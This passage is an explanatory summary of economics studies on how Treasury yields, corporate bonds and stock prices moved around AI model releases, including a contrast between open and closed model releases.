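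If investors believed that faster AI progress meant faster growth or a greater danger of extinction, yields should have risen after the releases, but they fell. In the simplest model, the fall means that each release lowered investors' forecast of yearly growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their yearly probability of extinction or limitless abundance by about 0.1 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to 1.5 points for growth or 2.9 points for the probability. It is hard to believe that watching AI improve made investors so much more pessimistic about growth or less worried about extinction.

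Maresca's later model offers a better explanation, which is that good news for AI companies may be bad news for the people who buy safe bonds. Kung, Lustig and Paron proposed another in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026), which is that faster growth would bring in more tax and so make government debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi's findings count somewhat against the tax explanation, because the cost of insuring against a US default mostly didn't move around the releases, and corporate bond yields also fell after good news.

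The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares showed no unusual movements for most of the period around the releases of new models, even when Metaculus forecasters predicted an earlier date for AGI. Investors may have already expected the models, or they may not have thought that an earlier date for AGI would change Nvidia's profits.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, also included open models, which anyone can download and modify. Long-term yields fell around the release of closed models but rose around the release of open ones, possibly because investors expect freely available AI to spread its benefits more widely. That would bring the economy closer to the one Chow and colleagues assumed. Because yields moved in opposite directions, AI releases as a whole may have changed interest rates less than the study of mostly closed models suggests.
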